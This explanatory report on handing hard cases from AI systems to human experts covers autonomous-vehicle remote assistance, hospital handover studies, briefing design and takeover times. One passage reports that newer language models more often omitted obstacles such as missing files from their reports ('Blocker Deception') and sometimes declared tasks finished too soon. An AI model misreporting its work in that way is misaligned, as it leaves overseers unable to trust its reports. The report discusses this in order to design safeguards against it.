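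What the system does by default while it waits needs as much thought as the referral. If a customer may want to cancel one of two orders, leaving both in place for an hour is probably harmless. If one of them is about to leave the warehouse, the harmless default is to hold the shipment. The system made the referral because carrying on might be wrong, so carrying on unchanged is rarely a good default.

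Late answers are dangerous too. Suppose an expert approves deleting the 12 files in a folder, but the approval reaches the agent two hours later, when the folder contains 15. A ten-minute expiry time would catch this, but it would also reject sound advice about a folder that hadn't changed. A more precise method is to tie the approval to the 12 files the expert saw and have the agent ask again if anything has changed. May Mobility reports that its system stops vehicles from carrying out expired commands. Waymo's cars check advice against current conditions, and the company gives the example of a car that waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

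### What the vehicle companies told the senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long communication with their remote staff takes and what happens when the connection fails. The table combines their letters with later answers that his office published. A dash means that the company disclosed no figure or that neither document describes a response.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | If the connection fails or nobody replies |
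|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – | moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | – | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – | keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over |
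| Zoox | – | 333 ms | can reach a minimal risk condition without help |

The senator's office considers this range a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The difference matters because a remote driver corrects the steering continually, with every correction late by the full delay, while an assistant's advice is late only once.

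The network causes only a small part of the delay in remote assistance. Using Waymo's centres abroad instead of its American ones adds about a fifth of a second to a round trip, and a car at 65 miles per hour travels 6 metres in that extra time. If the assistant takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car travels 145 metres. Yet of the seven companies, only Waymo described the whole time from request to answer, and it gave no number. Worst-case times matter more than averages, and they should include the wait for a free assistant.

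Network delay matters most for Tesla, because its staff can drive a car directly. At the limit of 10 miles per hour, a car moves more than a metre in 300 milliseconds. Tesla reports that its system checks the connection quality before accepting commands and allows direct driving to begin only from a standstill, but it did not disclose how long the delay is.

The companies also differ in when their cars ask for help. Motional describes a car that recognises an unusual situation, stops safely and then requests help with a proposed plan. Waymo's cars may ask while still driving, sometimes when they could confidently proceed, and the company reports that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Asking early lets a car keep driving while it waits, which makes the time budget easier to meet, but it also sends the assistants many questions that turn out not to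 need an answer.

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Zoox added that this holds even if the assistant's view of the scene is out of date. A car can refuse a path with an obstacle in it, but it is less able to check advice about whatever confused it. A Waymo car, for example, passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

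### When stopping is dangerous

Almost all these arrangements end with the vehicle stopping, which is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train. Stopping can also harm people who have nothing to do with the trip, as in the San Francisco blackout. Other systems cannot stop safely at all. An aircraft must keep flying, and a ventilator must keep a patient breathing, while somebody works out what is wrong.

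Even so, stopping in a bad place may be better than continuing blindly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car with a minor sensor fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing if it drives to the next shoulder, and a 1 in 10,000 chance for each minute it stands in its lane. Stopping in the lane carries half the risk of driving on if help takes five minutes, but three times the risk if help takes half an hour. Now suppose the car has lost its forward sensors and has a 1 in 20 chance of crashing on the way to the shoulder. If the crashes are equally severe, stopping in the lane is the worse choice only if help takes more than eight hours. BSI's two examples follow the same logic, as the car drives to the shoulder after the minor fault but stops immediately when its lidar is damaged.

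The calculation also shows that the best holding state depends on the queue. Stopping in the lane can be right when assistants answer in seconds but wrong during a citywide emergency, and a car that has already stopped should reassess its holding state as the wait grows. Operators can also keep the queue short. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are, and will add staff, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. If Motional's staff can't resolve a situation remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send people to it, so its holding state has to remain tolerable until they arrive.

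Regulators have begun to deal with autonomous vehicles that make bad stops. California's new rules let local emergency officials electronically order vehicles out of an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report more about vehicles that become immobilised, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. At the UN, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that a vehicle leaving the conditions it was built for must aim to stop safely and in line with traffic rules. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out in April that the draft regulation did not define an unsafe stopping place or require companies to report a stop in one, so a company would have to report a car that failed to reach its holding state but not one that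 reached it on a railway crossing.

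## What to tell the expert

Reaching an expert in time does not help if the expert misjudges the case. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

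These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The incident happened in daylight and clear weather, and there was no crash. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant replied, so until it got help, the Waymo car had done better than the human drivers around it. A fifth vehicle followed the Waymo car past the bus.

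The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". Its preliminary report also omits what the assistant could see, how long the answer took, which replies the screen offered and the car's level of confidence that the signals were on. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the root cause before then. The exchange still shows where a short briefing can go wrong.

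### What a better question might have changed

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An assistant who recognised the bus but couldn't see its lights couldn't accurately answer yes or no. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible reply, would have avoided this. Adding "If you answer no, the car will drive past" would also have shown the assistant how much depended on the reply.

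The view may also have affected the answer. A still picture can catch a flashing light between flashes, so a few seconds of video and a close-up of the stop arm would be better evidence. If the assistant could see the other vehicles driving past, "No" may have seemed more plausible.

Finally, the car could have required more than one "No" before it moved. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car is 90% sure the signals are on, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

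(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 16%

A second "No" from another assistant would reduce this to 0.4%, if the two make mistakes independently. They might not, because both could be looking at the same poor image. But the car had already stopped safely, so asking for a second opinion would have done little harm. The car could also have waited until the bus folded its stop arms, without asking an assistant.

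### What hospitals learned from structured handovers

Much of the evidence on briefings comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. The best-known method is I-PASS, named after the initials of its five parts. The doctor going off duty begins with illness severity, usually by calling the patient stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who may get worse. The next three parts are a patient summary, an action list, and situation awareness, which means what might go wrong and what to do if it does. In the last part, synthesis by the receiver, the doctor coming on duty repeats the main points.

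*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals. The researchers recorded errors for six months, introduced the method over the next six, and then recorded errors for another six, in the same months of the year as the first period. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
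|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Preventable adverse events (errors that harmed a patient) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 | 36% fewer |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 | not significant |

Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, so the doctors communicated better without spending longer on it.

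The study had no group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other changes over those 18 months could explain part of the improvement. Starmer and colleagues took several precautions, such as not telling the doctors who classified each incident whether it came from before or after the change. Harm that no doctor could have prevented, which better handovers should not affect, stayed about the same. But although handovers improved at all nine hospitals, errors fell significantly at only six and rose slightly at two. Leaving out the hospital where errors fell most would reduce the overall improvement from 23% to about 17%.

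Besides introducing the mnemonic, the hospitals gave doctors a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, had senior staff observe their handovers and give feedback, and put up posters promoting the programme. The study can't show which of these mattered, so an organisation that only adds five headings to its referral form should not expect 23% fewer errors.

A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), adapted the method for surgical patients at two trauma centres. After eighteen months, written handovers had improved on eight of nine measures, but rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients treated before the change and the 972 treated after it.

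This does not contradict the earlier result. Stenquist and colleagues had fewer than a fifth as many patients, and they measured complications that have many causes besides a poor handover. The children's hospitals employed nurses to search the records for errors, which the surgeons could not afford. Stenquist's result still shows that a well-filled form is weak evidence of better care. The scores also measured only whether information was present, and a handover can include every item even though some are wrong.

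Many projects still measure little beyond whether staff follow the handover method. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital, found that the share of handovers mentioning illness severity rose from 22% to more than two-thirds between the first two rounds. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, from another Sudanese hospital, also compares handovers before and after training. Such audits cannot show that patients benefit.

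At a change of shift, a doctor hands over a list of patients to another doctor with similar skills, whereas the turbine AI refers a single hard case to someone with more expertise. Similar information probably matters in both situations, but how much it helps may be quite different.

### What people leave out

Without a fixed structure, even experienced doctors leave out important information and include unnecessary detail when they hand over patients. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) describes 30 hospital doctors in Geneva who each handed over six patients after a simulated night shift. Three senior doctors had agreed beforehand on a list of what each handover should contain. Only 37% of what the participants passed on was on the list, and they left out 48% of the items on it. Doctors with several more years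 of experience did no better. The list was a matter of judgement, so another panel might have produced different figures.

The handovers were also poorly ordered. Nearly all began with the patient's history, and about half ended with how ill the patient was. More than half gave no warning of what might happen next. When the participants received a handover at the start of the shift, all asked questions, but only one summarised what they had heard, and for only one patient.

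An AI system could easily have the same faults. It has access to every log and sensor reading and can include them all in its handover without effort, but the specialist then has to read them.

Filling in a form automatically does not solve this either. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, studied a children's unit where an earlier programme had brought each part of I-PASS into at least 97% of handovers, but within 18 months doctors were using it less consistently. The hospital then introduced software that arranged each patient's details under the I-PASS headings and kept test results up to date. With the software in place, 52% of spoken handovers included a patient summary and 25% ended with the receiver repeating the main points. A one-hour lecture raised these figures to 82% and 37%, still well below the original level.

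Tufts and colleagues suspect that doctors relied on the screen and stopped mentioning what was already on it. They did not measure handovers just before the software arrived, so it may have helped somewhat. Doctors liked that it saved time but complained of too much detail on simple cases. They also noticed that the night doctor received no handover for a patient from another department if nobody remembered to add them.

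Busy staff abandon a form that demands the same effort for every case. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at an Atlanta hospital used a written I-PASS form 45% of the time during a trial and stopped using it when the trial ended. In interviews, the doctors asked for short notes on the patients they were worried about and a message linked to the patient's record. They also valued knowing that the other doctor had received the message. This suggests that an AI system should send a brief question when one fact is missing, and a full briefing only when the expert has to diagnose the fault.

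### Control rooms and software failures

Other high-risk workplaces put more effort into checking that the new person is ready. In 2004, Emily Patterson and colleagues listed 21 strategies from handovers they had observed at NASA's mission control in Houston, at nuclear power plants and at dispatch centres for trains and ambulances. For example, people starting a shift looked through the logs before talking to the person they were replacing, so they could ask better questions. Staff sometimes delayed a handover when the process they were controlling was unstable. The researchers did not test whether these strategies prevented errors.

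An expert who joins a case halfway needs to look at the data and ask questions, so the AI should be able to answer follow-up questions after it sends the briefing. It should also delay the transfer if, for example, a turbine is shutting down, unless the expert is needed for the shutdown.

Software companies face a similar problem when a service fails and the response outlasts one person's shift. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's book on running large services, recommends that responders keep a shared document up to date. It also recommends that the person in charge say explicitly that they are handing over, and stay on the call until their successor has firmly acknowledged taking over. This makes clear who is in charge. In the surgical safety reports that Stenquist and colleagues examined, confusion about who was responsible for a patient was the most frequent communication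 problem.

### When the AI writes the note

Language models write fluent handover notes, but a fluent note can include an invented detail or leave out something important. An expert can catch an invented temperature reading by following a link to the sensor record. To catch an omission, the expert has to read through the original records, which is the work the note was supposed to save.

An early test shows why automatic scores can mislead. In 2024, Vince Hartman and colleagues used language models to write notes for 1,600 emergency patients who were moving to a hospital ward. The models' notes scored higher than the doctors' original notes on automatic measures of how closely a note matched the patient's record. Three emergency physicians then rated a sample of 50, giving the models' notes 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, and the doctors' notes 4.36 and 4.50. They judged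 none of the models' notes to be a critical danger to a patient. Models have improved greatly since then, but a note's resemblance to the record is still a poor test of whether it contains what the next person needs.

More capable models do not necessarily write more complete reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file that had blocked part of the work, than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that both models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has an entry titled "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company regards such omissions as misleading and not merely careless.

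OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions but do not eliminate them. An organisation that builds its own agent on the same models would have to write and test its own instructions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also found some of GPT-6.2's responses confusing and said that it sometimes declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI believed that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

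An AI's briefing is more likely to leave things out where it describes what the AI believes it has already settled. Nearly all the tickets from the coding agents that Chen and colleagues studied identified the obstacle, but those agents had stopped to ask for help, so the obstacle was the subject of the ticket. An agent that works around an obstacle and reports on the finished job has no such prompt to mention it.

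Suppose the AI on the wind farm tries to count metal particles in the gearbox oil, which are a sign of wear, but the counter doesn't respond. If the briefing lists only the tests that found a problem, the specialist may assume that the oil was clean. The right next step is different if the oil couldn't be checked.

The safest remedy is to have the software around the model record every failed command and every sensor that did not respond, and add them to the briefing automatically, instead of relying on the model to remember and disclose them. The software can also reject a briefing if a reading in it doesn't match the log. An agent may work for many hours and make hundreds of failed attempts, so the software should group repeated failures and put those that affect the decision first.

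### A briefing for one turbine alarm

Suppose that at 9.10 a.m. turbine 14, which has the new type of gearbox, begins to vibrate in a way the AI cannot explain. The vibration is below the warning level, and the oil temperature is normal. Under the wind farm's list of permitted faults, the turbine may run at half power for up to 12 hours. The specialists go home at 5 p.m. The briefing might look like this:

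| Part | What the specialist reads |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Should turbine 14 stop, stay at half power or return to full power? Please answer by 5 p.m. If nobody answers, it will stop by 9.10 p.m. |
| Current state | At half power since 9.12 a.m. Vibration steady and below the warning level. Oil temperature normal. |
| Evidence | New vibration peak since 9.10 a.m. on sensor A, and a weaker one on sensor B. Links: both recordings, yesterday's recordings, oil temperature. |
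| What the AI tried | Restarted sensor A: no change. Reduced power: both peaks became weaker. Oil-particle counter: no response in two attempts. |
| What the AI thinks | Loose sensor, 97%. This figure is unreliable because the AI has no past cases from this gearbox model. The peak on sensor B counts against a loose sensor. |
| What it does not know | Whether there is metal in the oil. What normal vibration looks like for this gearbox. |
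| Options | Stop: easy to reverse, but loses power. Half power: easy to reverse if the gearbox is sound, allowed until 9.10 p.m. Full power: may cause permanent damage. |

The specialist learns from the first row what kind of work is coming. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016) reports that emergency staff agreed severity should come first. They also liked the action list because it showed whether they needed to watch a patient, follow up on test results or start from scratch. A specialist who gets another call after ten seconds will at least know that turbine 14 can wait until the afternoon. If the briefing began with the turbine's maintenance history, the specialist would have to remember the details before knowing which of them mattered. This advice is based mostly on the opinions of staff at one hospital.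 I-PASS also puts severity first, but its trial tested the whole programme, so we don't know how much the order contributed.

The rows on evidence and on the AI's opinion separate observations from interpretation. If the AI wrote "Vibration from a loose sensor", the specialist couldn't tell that it had measured the vibration but only guessed at the cause. The links lead to the recordings themselves because the AI's summary may leave out the feature it doesn't understand.

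The handover should include the AI's 97% confidence figure and explain that it means very little for a gearbox the AI has never seen. Leaving the figure out would hide how much confidence the AI can assign to a wrong answer, which the people who maintain the AI need to know.

The options row gives the consequences of each choice, which the question to the assistant in Austin did not. A specialist who is only 90% sure that the gearbox is sound should still stop the turbine, since a 10% chance of losing 30,000 on a failing gearbox is worse than a 90% chance of losing 600 by stopping a healthy turbine. The briefing should also make clear what the AI will do if the expert doesn't answer. According to OpenAI, if a user doesn't reply to a question from GPT-6 Astra, the model continues with sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

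Saving even a little time on each case matters when experts are almost fully occupied. At 7.6 referrals an hour and 15 minutes a case, the mean wait on the wind farm is 2 hours 19 minutes. If good briefings reduced each case to 12 minutes, the two specialists could resolve ten cases an hour instead of eight, and the mean wait would fall to about 16 minutes. If poor briefings added three minutes to each case, the specialists could resolve fewer than seven an hour and the backlog would never clear. However, a very short briefing can lead an expert to a quick but wrong answer, and even a good one doesn't immediately give the expert a full grasp of the situation.

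### When the AI's opinion comes too early

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one hears. A specialist who reads "loose sensor, 97%" at the top of the page may look for signs of a loose sensor and give less weight to the peak on the second sensor.

In a test of this published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions, though comparing right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with none.

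The risk is greater for referrals than for ordinary cases, because referrals are where the AI is most often wrong. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a specialist makes mistakes in 5% of cases without seeing the AI's opinion. Seeing it lowers this to 3% when the AI is right and raises it to 20% when the AI is wrong. The AI gets 2% of all alarms wrong, but in the first wind-farm example it was out of its depth on 15 of the 60 alarms it referred, or 25%. The specialist's overall error rate would then be:

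| Cases the specialist sees | AI wrong | Without the AI's opinion | With the AI's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all alarms | 2% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Referred alarms | 25% | 5% | 7.3% |

With these figures, the AI's opinion does more harm than good once the AI is wrong in more than about 12% of the cases the expert sees. A trial on ordinary cases could therefore show that the AI's opinion helps experts, even though it makes them worse at the cases handed over to them.

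One solution is to hide the AI's diagnosis until the specialist has recorded a first impression. The specialist can then compare the two and change their mind. This takes time, and it withholds information that might be useful, such as a rare fault that the AI has found in another wind farm's records. It makes most sense when the case is new to the AI, a wrong answer would be expensive and there is time for a second look. For simple questions, or when time is short, showing the diagnosis after the evidence may be a reasonable compromise. The AI should then also give the strongest evidence against its diagnosis, as the turbine briefing does with sensor B.

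An AI can still influence the specialist when it hides its diagnosis. If it selects three of 50 recordings because they fit a loose sensor, the specialist may reach the same conclusion without being told. A briefing can reduce this risk by including a few standard recordings that the AI does not choose. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Asking "What is causing this vibration?" leaves more possibilities open than asking "Is the sensor loose?"

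However, people do not always accept what the AI suggests. In Austin, the AI's question raised the possibility of a school bus with active signals, and the human assistant wrongly rejected it. Protecting the expert's independence would not have prevented that mistake, but better evidence or a check on the answer might have.

### Reading the answer back

I-PASS ends with the receiver repeating the main points, because the person giving the briefing cannot otherwise tell what the receiver has understood. The studies in Geneva and at the children's unit found that people often skip this step. Staff in Heilman and colleagues' study worried about how long it would take. Most preferred to give one or two sentences per patient after the whole list, but an expert who receives one referral at a time can repeat the main points immediately.

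In the wind farm example, the specialist might reply: "New gearbox, cause unknown, oil not checked. Stop turbine 14 and send a technician to take an oil sample." The first sentence shows that the specialist noticed the failed oil test. If the reply had been "The oil is clean, so return to full power", the AI could have pointed out the mistake before acting. If the specialist had only clicked "approve", the AI could not have told what the specialist believed.

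The AI should then repeat the instruction and confirm that it will stop turbine 14 now, leave the others running and wait for the specialist's permission to restart. This catches a different mistake, in which the specialist understands the case but the AI misinterprets the answer. Both should also confirm who is responsible for the next step. If each expects the other to call the technician, the turbine will stand still and nobody will take the sample.

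Software can check simple answers against the evidence, but it should not require the two to agree. The AI asked because it might be wrong, so an expert who contradicts it may be right. A useful check shows the expert which fact conflicts with the answer and lets them confirm or change it. If the car in Austin still detected flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, it could have responded to the assistant's answer by reporting them and showing a close-up. This would have taken a few more seconds, with the car stationary.

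## How well experts take over, and how their skills fade

A briefing can give a specialist the facts about a turbine, but it can't restore skills lost through lack of practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to cause this loss. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then stop doing the easy, frequent work that kept them skilled, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine work.

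Her main examples came from industrial plants. When experienced operators change a setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators repeatedly overshoot and correct. After months of only watching, a former expert may perform like a beginner, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also get worse at diagnosing faults, because people most easily recall knowledge they use often, and operators learn how the process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens.

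Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In plants under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately has no time for this. Keeping operators in front of the screens doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

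Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. If a better AI halved the number of hard alarms on the wind farm, the specialists would have shorter queues but half the practice, and the alarms that still reached them would probably be harder. Her paper argues from earlier studies, so it doesn't show how much skill people lose or which remedies work. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that her warnings still apply to AI, and that AI adds new problems because people struggle to see its limits.

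### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Mica Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. A person can perceive what is happening without understanding it or being able to predict what will follow.

An airliner's crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows the difference. The crew wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R" into the flight computer, but in its database "R" meant a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali, and the pilots didn't notice for more than a minute. They then worked out what the computer was doing and steered back towards their course, descending all the while. They knew their altitude, but according to Endsley nothing indicates that they realised how close the ground was.

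In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. Participants chose routes in a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on the system took longer to decide after it failed, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The researchers thought this was most likely because people process information less actively when a machine chooses for them. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

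*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) separated choosing an action from carrying it out. While the automation worked, its 30 participants did best when they chose the action and the computer carried it out. When the automation failed, people recovered better if they had been carrying out part of the task themselves. Recovery was slowest when people could line up a series of tasks in advance, according to Endsley. The arrangement that works best in normal operation may therefore prepare people poorly for a failure.

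These participants had been at the screen before the failure. A turbine specialist called about turbine 14 was working on something else, so the experiments probably understate how much the specialist has to catch up on.

### From first response to full control

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they prompt the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times under different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, so they may have been able to take over sooner.

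The meta-analysis also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Sound added to a visual warning, or used instead of one | 1.41 seconds faster |
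| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |

The last row is the most relevant to experts who are rarely consulted. A single earlier takeover made people about a second faster, and most studies ask each participant to take over several times. Their average times may therefore be too low for someone who hasn't taken over for a year.

The average is also limited because nearly all the studies used simulators, and drivers who never responded were usually left out of the calculation. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), who reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found that a sizeable minority of drivers need much longer than the mean. They recommend adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation, since a very early warning can seem like a false alarm. *Research on Takeover Safety of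 Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving their lane.

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first brakes or steers, which may be well before the driver has the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.9 seconds to regain control of the car. In the slowest case, regaining control took 21.2 seconds after the button press.

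Other measures give longer times still. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that speed and steering settled within eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin response took longer. They also describe experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In another study they cite, about a quarter of drivers still had trouble staying in their lane more than five minutes after taking over.

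In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied drivers who resumed control in a simulator. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* reports that these drivers, travelling at 70 miles per hour, needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At that speed, a car travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

The studies disagree partly because they define control differently and tested different roads and reasons for the takeover. Drivers also take longer when they have more time. In a simulation without an emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers with little time sometimes brake or swerve dangerously, so a short takeover time can be a bad sign. An organisation that times its experts should therefore record when they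 reach a sound decision, not just when they open the case.

### Starting with no view of the scene

A remote assistant has to understand a scene without having seen what led up to it. In 2017, Zhenji Lu and colleagues tested how quickly people can do this by showing 34 participants animated clips of traffic, 1 to 20 seconds long, from the driver's position. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. The placements stopped improving once clips lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but the speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

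Someone who answers within five seconds may therefore know roughly where the other cars are but not which ones are getting closer. That is enough for some questions, such as whether a lane is coned off, but a poor basis for telling a car to pull out into traffic. This limitation supports the arrangement at Waymo and most of its competitors, in which a remote assistant answers a narrow question and the car judges when it is safe to move.

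The participants in that experiment were not trained assistants, and they watched clear animations. Real assistants have several camera views and more experience, but also delays and imperfect video. Specialists in remote driving told Felix Tener and Joel Lanir in interviews that the difficulties included the lack of sound and of a sense of motion. A short replay of the moments before the request would help with some of these problems. It would also help the turbine specialist, because a vibration that has doubled in an hour calls for a different response from one that has been steady all week.

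### Taking over from a chatbot at Alibaba

In customer service, the person who takes over has to deal with the customer's mood as well as the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. It involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats, including those from a two-week baseline. For the 17 days after the baseline, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled some standard requests. They handled all other requests themselves, while the remaining 345 workers handled everything without the agent.

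Only 5.8% of the chats were of the kind the AI could take. Among these, chats in the AI group were about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were not clearly more likely to come back with the same problem within a week, though an hour-by-hour analysis found a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

The AI passed a chat to its supervisor when software detected a request beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation) or a frustrated customer (an emotional escalation). Supervisors could also step in unprompted. Wang and colleagues compared each type of chat with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish. They report changes in the logarithm of the duration, which the table converts to percentages.

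| What happened | Share of AI-run chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | 6.0 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3.2 points fewer (not significant at the 5% level) | 0.52 lower |
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | no clear change | 0.86 lower |

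People could therefore rescue a chat that had exceeded the AI's abilities, though this took some extra time, but they did much worse once the customer was frustrated. Timing seems to be part of the reason, since emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, while technical escalations and unprompted interventions came fairly early.

Workers also sent fewer messages after emotional escalations than after technical ones (8.9 on average, against 10.0) and made less effort to diagnose the problem or offer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they think a chat can't be saved. But a late takeover may also leave less to discuss, and some customers may have stopped replying.

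The comparison between types of escalation is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole, because Alibaba assigned workers at random but not escalations. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, the subject and the worker's record, among other things. They could not match a customer who became frustrated halfway through with one who would have become just as frustrated with a person. The emotional group contains chats that had already gone badly, while its comparison group includes chats that went well, and this exaggerates the damage. Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when the AI finished alone, so some of the decline after a takeover may reflect customers' dislike of the AI rather than how well the worker handled the chat.

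The clearest benefit was in the chats that the AI took no part in. Workers who supervised the AI switched away from these chats less often, finished them about 2% faster and got ratings 0.09 points higher. The pay scheme may have contributed, because Alibaba still paid a quality bonus for these chats but paid for the AI-eligible ones by number alone. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster and quality did not change significantly.

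These were gig workers rather than scarce experts. They had about a year's experience on average, followed standard procedures and handled around three chats at once. The AI was also an early agent from 2024. The timing result is still plausible elsewhere, since Gulati and colleagues found that coding and office agents also benefit most from some kinds of help early in a task. A turbine AI that spends an hour restarting sensors and changing settings before it calls a specialist may have disturbed the evidence and used up much of the available time.

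### What happens to unused skills

The best-known evidence that AI can erode experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

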